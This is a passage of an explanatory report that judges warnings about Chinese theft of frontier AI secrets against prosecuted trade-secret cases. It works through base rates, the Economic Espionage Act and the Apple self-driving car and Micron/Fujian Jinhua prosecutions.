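# Prosecuted thefts of technology for China as a guide to warnings about AI theft

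## How can past theft cases help judge a warning about AI theft?

Trade-secret theft became a federal crime in the United States in 1996, when Congress passed the Economic Espionage Act. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not public and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect, such as a product's source code or a chip's layout. In many cases under the act, the alleged recipient was a company, institution or state body in China. The best-known of these cases concern Apple's car project, Micron's memory chips, GE's jet engines and the computing infrastructure behind Google's AI models. In the Google case, a jury convicted a former Google engineer in early 2026.

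Officials, researchers and company heads warn that China will steal secrets from the frontier AI developers, the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable models. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, that within 12 to 24 months American laboratories would leak key breakthroughs towards human-level AI to the Chinese Communist Party. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Chinese spies were almost certainly targeting his company and others like it and might be succeeding, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies*. On 29 April 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to the heads of nine AI companies that China would do whatever it took, including corporate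 espionage, to overtake the United States in AI (Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026).

People often quote such warnings together, though their claims differ in strength. Frank Cilluffo, a former White House homeland security official, told a House committee in July 2026 that officers of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, would today be looking at frontier AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). His claim is about the spies' interest, while Amodei was nearly certain about attempts at theft but unsure whether they succeeded. Aschenbrenner predicted success and gave a date. Evidence that Chinese spies are interested does little to show that they will succeed.

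### What a thief could take

The warnings also differ over what is at risk. A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The weights then stay fixed, and anyone who has them and suitable computers can run the model. An AI developer's other secrets include its algorithms (methods that get more ability out of the same data and computing power), the code that implements them, and, at companies that make their own hardware, chip designs.

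Model weights are closer to a finished product than a stolen chip design or training method is. A chip design is useful only to someone with access to a factory and to engineers who can make the design work, and much of what those engineers know is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and no document captures. A stolen training method still requires data, a large computing cluster and an expensive training run. The senators' letter describes this as the difference between taking a blueprint and taking the finished product.

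Weights are harder to steal than methods in one respect, because nobody can memorize them. A thief has to copy a large file off the developer's machines or persuade an insider to do it. Methods can be passed on in conversation. Amodei spoke of secrets worth $100 million that amount to "a few lines of code", and Aschenbrenner complained that researchers discuss their work at San Francisco parties. Aschenbrenner also thought methods were more urgent to protect, because they help to build future models, while a set of weights is a single model. In 2024 he conceded that the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would do little for China without the methods used to build it. He feared the theft of weights from later systems that could do AI research themselves.

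A model's weights are a trade secret only as long as the developer keeps them secret. Some companies, including several Chinese ones, release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone may download, as Smalley (2026) explains in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. A rival can also come close to a closed model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies described distillation by Chinese firms as theft of trade secrets on an industrial scale, and the Chinese embassy rejected the accusation, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. A headline about AI "theft" may therefore refer to a leaked method, a copied file or many questions put to a chatbot through false accounts, and past cases are much more relevant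 to some of these than to others.

### Reference classes and base rates

Both Aschenbrenner and the senators cite the Google engineer as evidence. His case shows that such a theft can happen, but a forecast also requires some idea of how often such thefts happen, which a single case cannot provide.

Suppose a commuter wants to know how likely it is that someone will steal her bicycle if she leaves it at the station every night for a year. Last year 200 people did the same, and thieves took 10 of their bicycles. Those 200 bicycles are her reference class, the set of past cases she uses to estimate how likely a new event of the same kind is. The base rate is how often the event happens within the class, here 10 in 200, or 5 per cent a year. Her estimate depends on which class she chooses. Suppose 40 of the owners used thin cable locks and lost 8 bicycles, while the other 160 used steel locks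 and lost 2. If she owns a steel lock, the better class is the bicycles with steel locks, and her estimate is 2 in 160, a little over 1 per cent. If she owns a cable lock, her estimate is 8 in 40, or 20 per cent, which is sixteen times as high.

She might go further and count only bicycles of her own make with her own lock. Perhaps there were three, and one was stolen. One in three is a poor guide, because one theft fewer would make the rate zero and one more would make it two-thirds. The more closely the cases in a class resemble her own, the fewer there tend to be. The same problem arises in judging a warning about the theft of AI weights. Alper notes in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report from the autumn of 2026, that few thefts of model weights by hostile actors have come to light. A class limited to thefts of weights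 is almost empty, and a larger one has to include thefts involving memory chips and jet engines.

Collections of prosecuted thefts leave out the companies that kept their secrets, so they can't show how likely theft is. Similarly, a list of 10 stolen bicycles wouldn't tell a commuter the risk of theft if it left out the 190 that weren't stolen. The collections also miss some thefts, partly because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and its owner may never notice.

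The Department of Justice (2021) said that about 80 per cent of its economic espionage prosecutions allege a benefit to the Chinese state. That figure covers only cases prosecutors have brought, so it does not measure what fraction of companies lose secrets to China in a year, which is the number a worried AI developer would want. The share involving China also depends on which prosecutions are counted. In Bloomberg Law's *An Analysis of Economic Espionage Act Prosecutions* (2012), it is just under 30 per cent of all prosecutions under the act, about 40 per cent of those since 2008, and seven of the nine for economic espionage.

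### Two offences in one act

Those shares differ so much partly because the act created two crimes, whose current wording is in the U.S. Code's *Protection of Trade Secrets* (2023). Section 1832, the general crime of theft of trade secrets, applies to a person who knowingly steals, copies, sends or receives a trade secret, intends it to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and intends or knows that this will injure the owner. The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce. An individual faces up to 10 years in prison.

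Section 1831, economic espionage, covers the same acts when the person intends or knows that they will benefit a foreign government, a "foreign instrumentality" or a foreign agent. The maximum prison sentence is 15 years. Unlike ordinary trade secret theft, it does not require prosecutors to prove that the defendant meant to harm the owner, and the benefit need not be economic. The Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, uses the phrase "any manner of benefit".

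A company counts as a foreign instrumentality only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates it. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a law-review study of cases from 1997 to 2015, describes section 1831 as reaching theft for any foreign company, but the statutory definition is narrower. An engineer who takes files to a private start-up in Shenzhen has committed economic espionage only if the Chinese government has one of these ties to the start-up, or if he intends or knows that the theft will benefit that government in some other way.

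Hanjuan Jin, an engineer at Motorola, pursued a job with a company in China while on medical leave. On the day she returned, she copied thousands of confidential documents, and officers stopped her at the airport in Chicago as she was leaving for China. The judge convicted her on three counts of stealing trade secrets, acquitted her of economic espionage and sentenced her to four years. Her case is plainly a China-linked theft, but it is wrong to describe her as a convicted spy for China.

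A state may have been involved in a theft even when the charge is under section 1832. Bloomberg Law lists several reasons why prosecutors may prefer this lesser charge even when they suspect a government was involved. A government's involvement is hard to prove, and the sentencing guidelines for the two crimes were similar. Agents and prosecutors who began a case as ordinary theft also risked losing it to counterintelligence colleagues once they raised the possibility of a foreign government's role.

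Both sections also punish attempts and conspiracies. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, the government does not have to prove in these cases that the information was a trade secret, only that the defendant reasonably believed it was. A person can therefore be guilty even if no secret left the company. Such a conviction is good evidence of an attempt, but including it in a count of successful thefts would inflate the count.

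### The ladder of proof

A criminal case climbs through stages, and a newspaper may call it a theft at any of them.

| Rung | Who decides, and on what standard | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | FBI agents and prosecutors, on suspicion | Whether there was a crime at all |
| Charge | A magistrate judge or a grand jury, on probable cause | Everything the defence has to say |
| Plea or verdict | The defendant, by admitting guilt; or a jury or judge, on proof beyond reasonable doubt | Whether the evidence was legally sufficient; after a plea, whether the defendant admitted the original charge or a lesser one |
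| Judgment after trial | The trial judge, who may acquit if no rational jury could have convicted, or order a new trial in the interest of justice | Errors by the trial judge |
| Appeal | A panel of appeal judges, reviewing the record | Little, short of the Supreme Court |

Cases can fail at each step up. In 2015 FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, the chairman of Temple University's physics department, and prosecutors charged him with fraud, alleging that he had emailed the design of a secret device to researchers in China. The design was for a different device, whose patent was public, and prosecutors dropped the case. Two defendants in the sample behind *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* were charged under the Economic Espionage Act but pleaded guilty only to false statements and received probation. A jury convicted Walter Liew over DuPont's process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment,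 but in 2017 the appeal judges in *United States v. Liew* upheld part of the outcome, reversed part and sent the case back. The verdict against the Google engineer belongs on the third step, below any later ruling by the trial judge or an appeal court.

A count of prosecuted thefts will be wrong if it ignores how far each case got in court. Counting every charge makes the total too high by including people like Xi, but counting only convictions that survived appeal leaves out defendants who never came to trial, some of whom may well have done what the indictment alleges. Such defendants are common in China-linked cases because the United States and China have no extradition treaty. Four cases in the same sample were unresolved because the accused had fled. It is better to count each stage separately and state which stage a number comes from.

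### The China Initiative

Many summaries draw their cases from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that gave priority to cases linked to China from 2018 to 2022. Trade-secret theft came first among its goals, which also covered "non-traditional collectors" (the department's term for people such as researchers in laboratories and universities), unregistered lobbying for Beijing, supply chains for telephone networks, and bribery by Chinese companies that compete with American ones.

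The department's public list of examples, as of November 2021, mixes technology theft with other kinds of cases. The others include professors charged with hiding Chinese funding from American grant agencies, a man who tried to ship military raiding craft to China, and a telecoms employee accused of disrupting meetings in memory of the Tiananmen Square massacre. In the trade-secret cases, an Ohio couple who had worked as hospital researchers pleaded guilty and went to prison, a judge convicted a Chinese engineer after a four-day trial, and a businessman had been indicted over GE's silicon carbide electronics but not yet tried. United Microelectronics, a Taiwanese chipmaker, pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to help prosecute its co-defendant, the Chinese state-owned enterprise Fujian Jinhua, which was later acquitted.

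## What happened in the Apple car cases?

Between 2018 and 2023, federal prosecutors in northern California charged three engineers on Titan, Apple's secret self-driving car project, with stealing its secrets. Xiaolang Zhang pleaded guilty and was sentenced to prison. Jizhong Chen pleaded not guilty, and his case was still pending five years after his arrest. Weibao Wang flew to China on the night that agents searched his home, and he was still there when his indictment became public almost five years later. Only Zhang's case is known to have ended in a conviction, and he admitted to much less than appears in news reports, which often present all three cases as thefts for China.

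### Xiaolang Zhang

Zhang joined Apple in December 2015 and designed and tested circuit boards that analysed data from the car's sensors. The fullest public account of his case is an affidavit, or sworn statement, by the FBI agent Eric Proudfoot (2018), in *United States of America v. Xiaolang Zhang*. It gives the prosecution's side and includes only the facts Proudfoot thought necessary to justify a charge.

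Around 5,000 of Apple's more than 135,000 employees had permission to know about the project, and about 2,700, including Zhang, could open at least one of its confidential databases. Zhang had signed an agreement on intellectual property before he started, and two days after joining he attended secrecy training, where Apple told staff that family members should not have access to project information.

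He took paternity leave in April 2018 and travelled to China with his family. On 30 April he told his supervisor he was resigning to move back to China, where his mother was in poor health. Later in the meeting he said he planned to work for XMotors, a Chinese electric-car start-up now better known as XPeng, which was based in Guangzhou and had offices in California. The supervisor found him evasive and called in a colleague from product security. Zhang handed over two iPhones and a laptop, and Apple cut off his access to its buildings and network.

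The next day Apple's security staff began reviewing his records. In one database he had generated 581 rows of activity on 28 April, compared with 610 in the whole previous month. In another he had generated 3,390 rows over 28 and 29 April, more than twice his total for the nine months from July 2017 to March 2018. Security cameras had also recorded him entering the project's software and hardware laboratories on the night of Saturday 28 April, while he was still on leave. He left less than an hour later with a keyboard, some cables and a large box.

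When Apple interviewed him again on 2 May, Zhang at first denied being on campus during his leave. After the interviewers told him what they knew, he admitted that he had been there, downloaded files from the databases and sent them wirelessly to his wife's laptop. He also admitted taking two circuit boards and a Linux server from the hardware laboratory. He said he took the equipment before his leave began, because he was negotiating a transfer within Apple and thought it might help him in the new post. He said he wanted the data for his own study. He went home and came back within an hour with the laptop, the server and the boards.

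Retellings often obscure when the engineer removed the hardware. *Engineer admits stealing Apple Car trade secrets before trying to flee* (Hearing, 2022) reported that cameras had caught him stealing the boards and the server. In Proudfoot's affidavit, however, the cameras show only the keyboard, cables and box, and nothing establishes what the box contained.

Hearing also reported that Zhang had transferred 24 gigabytes of "highly problematic" data. Other accounts repeat this figure, but it does not appear in the affidavit. Proudfoot described a folder of about 40 gigabytes on the laptop and wrote that Apple's investigators had so far judged about 60 per cent of the laptop's data "highly problematic". The figure was probably calculated as 60 per cent of 40 gigabytes. If so, it is an estimate from an unfinished review by Apple's own staff, and no court has tested it.

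FBI agents searched Zhang's home on 27 June 2018. He told them that he had moved the files so that he could use them after returning his Apple laptop. On 7 July agents learned that he had bought a last-minute ticket to Hangzhou via Beijing, and they arrested him at San Jose airport after he had passed through security. He may have been trying to flee, as many reports say, since he was travelling alone at short notice ten days after the search. However, the ticket was a round trip, and he had told Apple that he already worked for XMotors at its office in Mountain View, California.

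Prosecutors based the criminal charge on only one file from the laptop, a 25-page document with schematics for one of the project's circuit boards. Zhang first pleaded not guilty, and a judge released him on a $300,000 bond with a GPS monitor, according to *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2018). He pleaded guilty to that one count on 22 August 2022, according to the court minutes in *United States v. Xiaolang Zhang* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022). The judge sealed the plea agreement, so any further facts that Zhang admitted in it are not public. His plea establishes that he stole a trade secret intending to benefit someone other than Apple, but not that the other files were trade secrets or that anyone at XPeng received the schematics.

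Prosecutors asked for a year in prison to deter other Silicon Valley employees, according to Law360's *USA v. Zhang*. On 5 February 2024 Judge Edward Davila sentenced Zhang to 120 days, followed by three years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay $146,984 in restitution, the amount the parties had agreed on. He imposed no fine. The court's sentencing minutes in *United States v. Xiaolang Zhang* (2024) also record that the government asked for a reduction under section 5K1.1 of the sentencing guidelines, which rewards defendants who give substantial help in investigating or prosecuting someone else. The minutes give no details of that help. The judge then reduced the sentence further and recommended a minimum-security camp near Zhang's family.

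Part of the reduction was for cooperation, so the short sentence is a poor measure of how serious the theft was. Zhang also forfeited seized items, including Apple papers on Titan and confidential documents from two chip companies, Marvell and TSMC. He faced no charge over the chip companies' documents, and the minutes do not record how he got them.

### Jizhong Chen

Apple hired Chen as a hardware engineer in mid-2018. According to Bloomberg, a colleague saw him taking photographs with a wide-angle lens inside the project's secure work space on 11 January 2019. NBC Bay Area reported in *Another Apple Engineer Accused of Stealing Autonomous Vehicle Trade Secrets* that Chen let Apple's security staff search his personal computer, where they found thousands of Apple files, including manuals, schematics and diagrams, along with about a hundred photographs taken inside an Apple building. Prosecutors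 said Chen admitted taking the photographs and backing up some 2,000 files to a personal drive.

Apple had put him on a performance improvement plan in December 2018, and he said that he had backed up his work as an "insurance policy". Apple disputed this because of the timing. It had also learned that he had recently applied, without disclosing it, for a job at a Chinese self-driving company that competed with the project. He had told Apple that he planned to visit his ill father in China, and agents arrested him the day before his flight.

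The charge against Chen also covers a small part of the material. It rests on two of the photographs, one of which shows an assembly drawing of a wiring harness for the car, according to Digital Trends. *Second Apple worker charged with stealing robocar data for Chinese firm* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that, according to prosecutors, Apple considered disclosure of the data "enormously damaging". The words "for Chinese firm" in the headline go further than the evidence in the article. Chen had applied to a Chinese firm, but nothing in the published allegations shows that the firm asked for the files or received any.

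Chen pleaded not guilty. He had no trial date in August 2022, and NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets*, published after Zhang's sentencing in 2024, still listed the case as pending. No later outcome has come to light, so his case can only be treated as a charge for now.

### Weibao Wang

Wang is accused of taking far more than Zhang admitted to or Chen is charged with. He joined the project as a software engineer in March 2016 and worked on algorithms for labelling real-world objects. The indictment, *United States of America v. Weibao Wang* (2023), alleges that in November 2017 he accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company developing self-driving cars. It calls the parent "Company One". He did not tell Apple that he was resigning until April 2018, more than four months later, and did not say where he was going.

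In May 2018, while Apple was also investigating Zhang, it reviewed access logs and found that Wang had opened large amounts of sensitive material in his last days at the company. Agents searched his home in Mountain View on 27 June, the same day they searched Zhang's. Wang told them he had no plans to travel. At 8.34 that evening he bought a one-way ticket to Guangzhou, and his plane left San Francisco shortly before midnight.

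Agents found the project's entire source code, as it stood at about the time he left Apple, on his personal desktop computer and an external drive. The six counts against him cover that code, the software that tracked objects and planned the car's behaviour and motion, the system's architecture, and descriptions of its hardware. The grand jury dated five of the counts to April 2018, when he was leaving, but dated the source code count to August 2016, five months after he joined and more than a year before he accepted the new job. If that date is right, at least one of the alleged thefts began long before he left, and the indictment contains no explanation for this.

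The grand jury also alleged that most of the files were last opened after Wang had left Apple, while he was working for Company One's subsidiary. This is the closest any of the three cases comes to showing that a new employer used material taken from Apple. It doesn't show that, though, because the files were on Wang's own machines at home, and he may have consulted them without passing them to anyone.

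The grand jury indicted him in secret in April 2023, and prosecutors unsealed the charges that May. He was still in China then, according to Just Auto. He faces up to 10 years in prison on each count, but no judge or jury has weighed the evidence against him.

### The employers and the Chinese state

Prosecutors charged the engineers but none of the companies they were joining. XPeng said in August 2022 that it was unclear on the details of Zhang's case and had taken no part in the investigation. It also said it had no dispute with Apple and no connection with the case, according to Collision Repair. XPeng had employed Zhang after he left Apple, so "no connection" is too strong if it refers to him. If XPeng meant only that it did not commission the theft or receive the files, its statement is consistent with the public record. Zhang told Apple that he had not forwarded the data to anyone,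 and prosecutors never publicly claimed that he had.

Nobody has officially named Wang's Company One. Just Auto noted that several news outlets identified him in 2023 as an executive at Jidu, an electric-car venture between the Chinese internet company Baidu and the carmaker Geely. Those reports are weak evidence of which company hired him in 2017, because they concern his employer five years after the alleged theft. Press accounts of the complaint also did not name the company to which Chen applied.

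Prosecutors charged all three men with ordinary trade-secret theft, not economic espionage. They did bring the espionage charge against the Google engineer, part of whose conviction a judge threw out in August 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Neither the affidavit against Zhang nor the indictment of Wang contains any claim that an official requested, paid for or received Apple's secrets. The lesser charge doesn't rule out a role for the Chinese state, but anyone who cites these cases as examples of state-directed theft needs evidence of that role from other sources.

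The way officials announced the charges could easily lead a reader to conclude, mistakenly, that prosecutors had accused Wang of working for Beijing. The Justice Department unsealed Wang's indictment with four other cases on the day it presented its Disruptive Technology Strike Force, a unit for protecting American technology from hostile nations, as the Daily Journal reported in *Former Apple employee accused of trade secret theft flees to China* (2023).

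### Engineers who take files to a new job

The Apple car cases fit a familiar pattern in which an engineer copies an employer's files while preparing to work for a competitor. Each man is said to have used access that came with his job, put the material on a personal or family device and been slow to tell Apple about his new employer. There is a plausible motive that doesn't involve a spy agency, since a new employer may reward an engineer who already knows how a rival solved a problem.

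Apple has since made a similar complaint about its watch. In August 2025 it sued the Chinese phone maker Oppo and Chen Shi, an engineer who had left Apple for Oppo that June. According to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Claims Ex-Employee, China’s Oppo Stole Trade Secrets* (2025), Apple accused Shi of secretly opening confidential documents on health sensors and holding dozens of one-to-one meetings with colleagues while hiding his new job. Oppo asked the judge to release it from the case, arguing that Apple had not accused it of receiving any trade secrets, as Law360 noted in *Apple Inc. v. Shi et al* (2025).

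American companies also accuse one another of stealing technology. Apple sued the chip start-up Rivos in 2022 over chip designs and settled in 2024, and the self-driving company Waymo settled a suit against Uber in 2018 over files that a former engineer had allegedly taken, according to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026). In the OpenAI lawsuit, Apple (2026) claims to have found "a pattern of theft" by OpenAI employees who used to work at Apple. It is suing Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who left for OpenAI in January 2026 after eight years at Apple. When JURIST reported on the lawsuit, Apple's claims were untested and the defendants had not yet responded.

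The Apple car cases therefore fit into two reference classes, thefts linked to China and thefts by engineers who change jobs. The second class is more useful to an AI developer as a guide to how such a theft would begin, because the warning signs at Apple involved resignations and unusual downloads. The destination matters more after the theft. Wang fled beyond the reach of American courts, which would have been much harder if he had joined a firm in Texas.

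The court papers also give the number of people who had the opportunity to steal, which most theft cases lack. About 5,000 employees had permission to know about the car project around April 2018, and prosecutors have charged three people over conduct that came to light between that spring and the following January. That is roughly one in 1,700, or one in 5,000 if only Zhang's conviction counts. Either rate could be too low, since Apple may have missed other thefts or dealt with them privately. It would also be a mistake to apply these rates to other companies, since Titan attracts attention because Apple caught people there.

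## Were Micron's memory designs stolen for Fujian Jinhua?

Prosecutors charged only the engineers in the Apple cases, but in the Micron case they also charged two companies, the Taiwanese chipmaker United Microelectronics (UMC) and Fujian Jinhua, a memory-chip maker owned by the Chinese state. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020, and a federal judge acquitted Jinhua in February 2024. Former Micron engineers did take confidential files to UMC, and UMC used at least one of the files in a project for Jinhua, but prosecutors failed to prove that Jinhua was criminally involved in the theft.

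### What the engineers took

Micron, based in Idaho, makes dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, the working memory that computers and phones use while running. It is the only American company that manufactures DRAM, and it supplies about 20 to 25 per cent of the world market. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018), which sets out eight of Micron's trade secrets and the grand jury's allegations, is still the most detailed public account of the prosecution's case.

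Most of the stolen material was closer to recipes for making chips, though people usually call it "designs". Three of the documents were "process travelers", which list every step in making a chip. One covered Micron's 25-nanometre memory (233 pages), another covered the next generation, at 20 nanometres (302 pages), and the third covered the most advanced generation Micron had at the time (360 pages). The nanometre figures are labels for generations of chip, and a smaller figure means a newer one. A 260-page companion document explained why Micron had changed each step from one generation to the next.

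Two spreadsheets gave the settings for implantation, in which machines fire charged atoms into silicon to control how its transistors behave. Another listed design rules, such as how far apart the parts of a chip must be so they don't interfere with one another. The remaining secret was the whole collection, including the way Micron had combined public and private knowledge into a working process.

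The grand jury valued the secrets at between $400 million and $8.75 billion. The higher figure includes research costs that the defendants supposedly avoided, so it doesn't measure what Micron lost.

### From Micron to UMC

Chen Zhengkun, also known as Stephen Chen, ran Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary. He resigned in July 2015 and joined UMC that September as a senior vice president. *Taiwanese Semiconductor Pleads Guilty, To Pay $60 Million Fine* (Brown, Klapow and Berns-Zieve, 2020) describes UMC as the world's fourth-largest contract chipmaker. UMC manufactured logic chips, which process data, from other companies' designs and had no advanced DRAM technology.

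Around January 2016, Chen helped negotiate an agreement under which UMC would develop DRAM and Jinhua would mass-produce it. Jinhua was to spend $300 million on development equipment and pay UMC another $400 million as the work progressed. The two companies would jointly own the results. Taiwan's economics ministry approved the deal that April. A company can lawfully pay another to develop technology it lacks, but UMC lacked DRAM technology too.

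Chen recruited several former Micron colleagues. One of them, J.T. Ho, allegedly took files on past, current and future generations of memory when he left in October 2015. Another, Kenny Wang, stayed at Micron until April 2016 and allegedly sent Ho confidential information in the meantime. The grand jury alleged that Wang downloaded more than 900 files in his last weeks and ran a program to remove traces of this. He told Micron that he was joining his family's business, signed a declaration that he had kept no documents, and started at UMC immediately.

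UMC later admitted the central facts, which appear in the US Department of Justice's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft*. Ho and Wang brought Micron's confidential information to UMC. When UMC's IT department found some of it on Ho's computer, Chen approved two laptops that were not connected to the company network, which let staff use the material without IT noticing. Wang used one file containing Micron's secrets to adjust the design rules for the new memory.

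While Taiwanese authorities were searching UMC's offices in February 2017, Ho and Wang asked another employee to hide papers, USB drives, a phone and a laptop. The authorities recovered one of the two off-network laptops. Someone had reformatted the hard drive of the other and hidden it.

This evidence is much stronger than anything public in the Apple cases. Micron's material reached the new employer's computers, a senior manager helped staff use it unnoticed, and some of it went into the new employer's product.

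### From UMC to Jinhua

The evidence against Jinhua was less direct. The Chinese state had founded the company in February 2016 with $5.65 billion to make DRAM, which the government had named a national priority. Jinhua therefore had a motive, but so did every other Chinese company trying to make memory chips.

The dates also make it harder to argue that Jinhua ordered the thefts. The grand jury alleged that Ho took his files in October 2015, about three months before the agreement and four months before Jinhua existed. Wang made his large downloads between February and April 2016, when UMC was already working for Jinhua. Jinhua's founders might still have encouraged Ho before they set up the company, but the grand jury didn't allege this.

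Three other facts connected Jinhua to the stolen material more closely. First, UMC and Jinhua jointly filed five patents and a patent application between September 2016 and March 2017, and the grand jury alleged that these contained information the same as or very similar to that in two of Micron's process travelers. Ho was an inventor on all of them. Jinhua could have been named on the patents without knowing where Ho's ideas came from, because the contract gave it joint ownership of whatever UMC developed.

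Chen also attended a recruiting fair in northern California in October 2016 with staff of both companies and Chinese officials, where he allegedly announced that UMC had transferred its memory technology to Jinhua. The indictment gives two versions of his remark. In one he referred to a 25-nanometre chip, the generation his Micron factory had made, and in the other to the 32-nanometre technology that UMC had contracted to develop. The second version sounds much like a contractor reporting that it had delivered the work.

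Chen became Jinhua's president in February 2017, the month of the Taiwanese raids. American law generally attributes to a company what its employees do and know in the course of their work, so if Chen used Micron's secrets as president, Jinhua could be guilty even if nobody else there knew about them. But the laptops, the altered design rules and the hidden devices all concerned his time at UMC.

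### The blacklisting

The grand jury returned its indictment in September 2018, and officials unsealed it on 1 November. In October, without needing a conviction, the Commerce Department put Jinhua on its Entity List, which restricts exports to companies the department considers a threat to American interests.

Jinhua's $6 billion plant was within months of full-scale production, according to *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*, a Bloomberg report carried by Air Freight News. The listing stopped Jinhua from buying American chipmaking equipment, and American and European suppliers and engineers left Jinjiang, the company's home city. Jinhua complained that the listing threatened its existence. In August 2023 the main association of global chip companies warned that Jinhua had become part of a secret network of factories that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, was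 building.

The blacklisting therefore did most of its damage more than five years before the verdict. It also means we can't judge the stolen recipes by the plant's troubles, because Jinhua lost access to the machines it needed before it could show whether the process worked at scale.

### UMC's plea, Taiwan and the civil suits

UMC pleaded guilty on 28 October 2020 to one count under section 1832, the ordinary trade-secret offence. The count fell under the subsection on receiving, buying or possessing secrets that the defendant knows were stolen. UMC paid a $60 million fine, which was then the second largest in any criminal trade-secret case and equalled 15 per cent of the lowest value the grand jury had put on the secrets. It also accepted three years' probation and agreed to help prosecute Jinhua. In return, the government dropped its other criminal charges against UMC, including economic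 espionage, and a parallel civil suit.

Announcing the plea, Deputy Attorney General Jeffrey Rosen said that UMC had stolen the secrets to help China become self-sufficient in computer memory. UMC admitted that it was developing the technology for Jinhua. But the offence it pleaded guilty to does not require intent to benefit a foreign government, and none of the facts the Justice Department listed concerned what Jinhua's managers knew.

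Taiwanese prosecutors had acted first, indicting Ho and Wang in 2017, according to AJOT's *Engineers Found Guilty of Stealing Micron Secrets for China*. In 2020 a district court in Taichung convicted three UMC employees and penalised the company. Air Freight News' *Engineers Found Guilty of Stealing Micron Secrets for China* reported that UMC called the penalty "excessively disproportionate" and said it would appeal, citing irregularities in the investigation. Carol Lin, a Taiwanese law professor, said before the verdict that such cases take so long in Taiwan that nobody could know when this one would be final. The 2020 verdict is best cited as a trial court's ruling.

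Micron sued UMC and Jinhua in California in December 2017. UMC settled in November 2021 for an undisclosed sum, according to Law360's *United States of America v. United Microelectronics Corporation et al*. Micron and Jinhua settled in December 2023 and dropped all claims against each other.

The second settlement is weak evidence about who was right. In May 2023 China had barred Micron's chips from "critical infrastructure", and Micron was trying to repair its relations with Beijing. It promised to invest a further 4.3 billion yuan in its Chinese packaging plant and sent its chief executive to visit. Micron therefore had commercial reasons to settle, whatever the strength of its case. The settlement also ended a suit in which Micron had to show only that its claim was more likely true than not, a lower standard of proof than the prosecutors faced. The US government had filed its own civil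 suit in 2018 to stop Jinhua from passing on the secrets or exporting products made with them to the United States. When UMC pleaded guilty in 2020, the Justice Department said that this suit would continue.

### Why the judge acquitted Jinhua

Jinhua pleaded not guilty in 2019. Three of the indictment's seven counts were against it: conspiracy to commit economic espionage, conspiracy to steal trade secrets, and receiving and possessing stolen secrets for the benefit of the Chinese state or one of its bodies. The counts for the thefts were against Wang and Ho alone.

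Judge Maxine Chesney heard the case in San Francisco in 2023 without a jury. Jinhua's chair testified by video from China that his company "would never" use stolen trade secrets, according to Law360's *USA v. United Microelectronics Corporation et al*. On cross-examination he couldn't explain how an outside auditor could have confirmed that its memory technology was free of stolen material. Prosecutors argued in closing that three executives had conspired to steal Micron's technology. Chen, Ho and Wang never appeared in court, because neither Taiwan nor China has an extradition treaty with the United States. Chen was the only one of them who had held senior posts at Micron, UMC and Jinhua.

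The judge found Jinhua not guilty on all three counts on 27 February 2024, according to Reuters' *Chinese firm Fujian Jinhua cleared of US allegations* (2024). She ruled orally, and the one-page written order gives no substantive reasons, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). The Bloomberg report says she concluded that prosecutors had failed to prove Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, but it does not identify which element of each offence was unproven.

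The charges suggest that Jinhua was acquitted mainly because prosecutors did not prove that it knowingly joined an agreement to steal. Conspiracy to steal trade secrets does not require a foreign government's involvement, so a failure to prove that Jinhua was an arm of the Chinese state could not explain the acquittal on that count. Doubts about whether Micron's files were trade secrets would not easily explain it either, since a reasonable belief that they were is enough for conspiracy. If Jinhua did not know that UMC was using stolen material, it was also not guilty of receiving stolen secrets, because that offence requires knowledge too.

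Another possible explanation is that the judge doubted that anyone had committed an act in the United States to further the crime, although her published order does not mention this. The Economic Espionage Act requires such an act before it applies to a foreign company's conduct abroad. Most of the events took place in Taiwan and China, which may be why the indictment contains so much about a recruiting fair and visits to equipment makers in California.

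The table separates the steps in the alleged chain, since the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Step | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers took Micron's files to UMC | Files on UMC's computers and devices | UMC admitted it |
| UMC used the files in its memory project | Design rules that Wang adjusted | UMC admitted it for one file |
| Micron's secrets reached Jinhua | Joint patents, Chen's remarks in California | A US judge acquitted Jinhua of receiving them |
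| Jinhua knew of the theft or agreed to it | Chen's move to Jinhua, the national priority on DRAM | A US judge acquitted Jinhua of conspiracy |

The acquittal means that the judge had a reasonable doubt about Jinhua's guilt, not that the company was found innocent. Jinhua's managers may have known that the technology they were buying was stolen. But prosecutors could not prove their case against Jinhua even after more than three years of cooperation from UMC, the company at the centre of the scheme. The government cannot appeal, because the Constitution bars trying a defendant twice for the same offence.

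### How people cite the case

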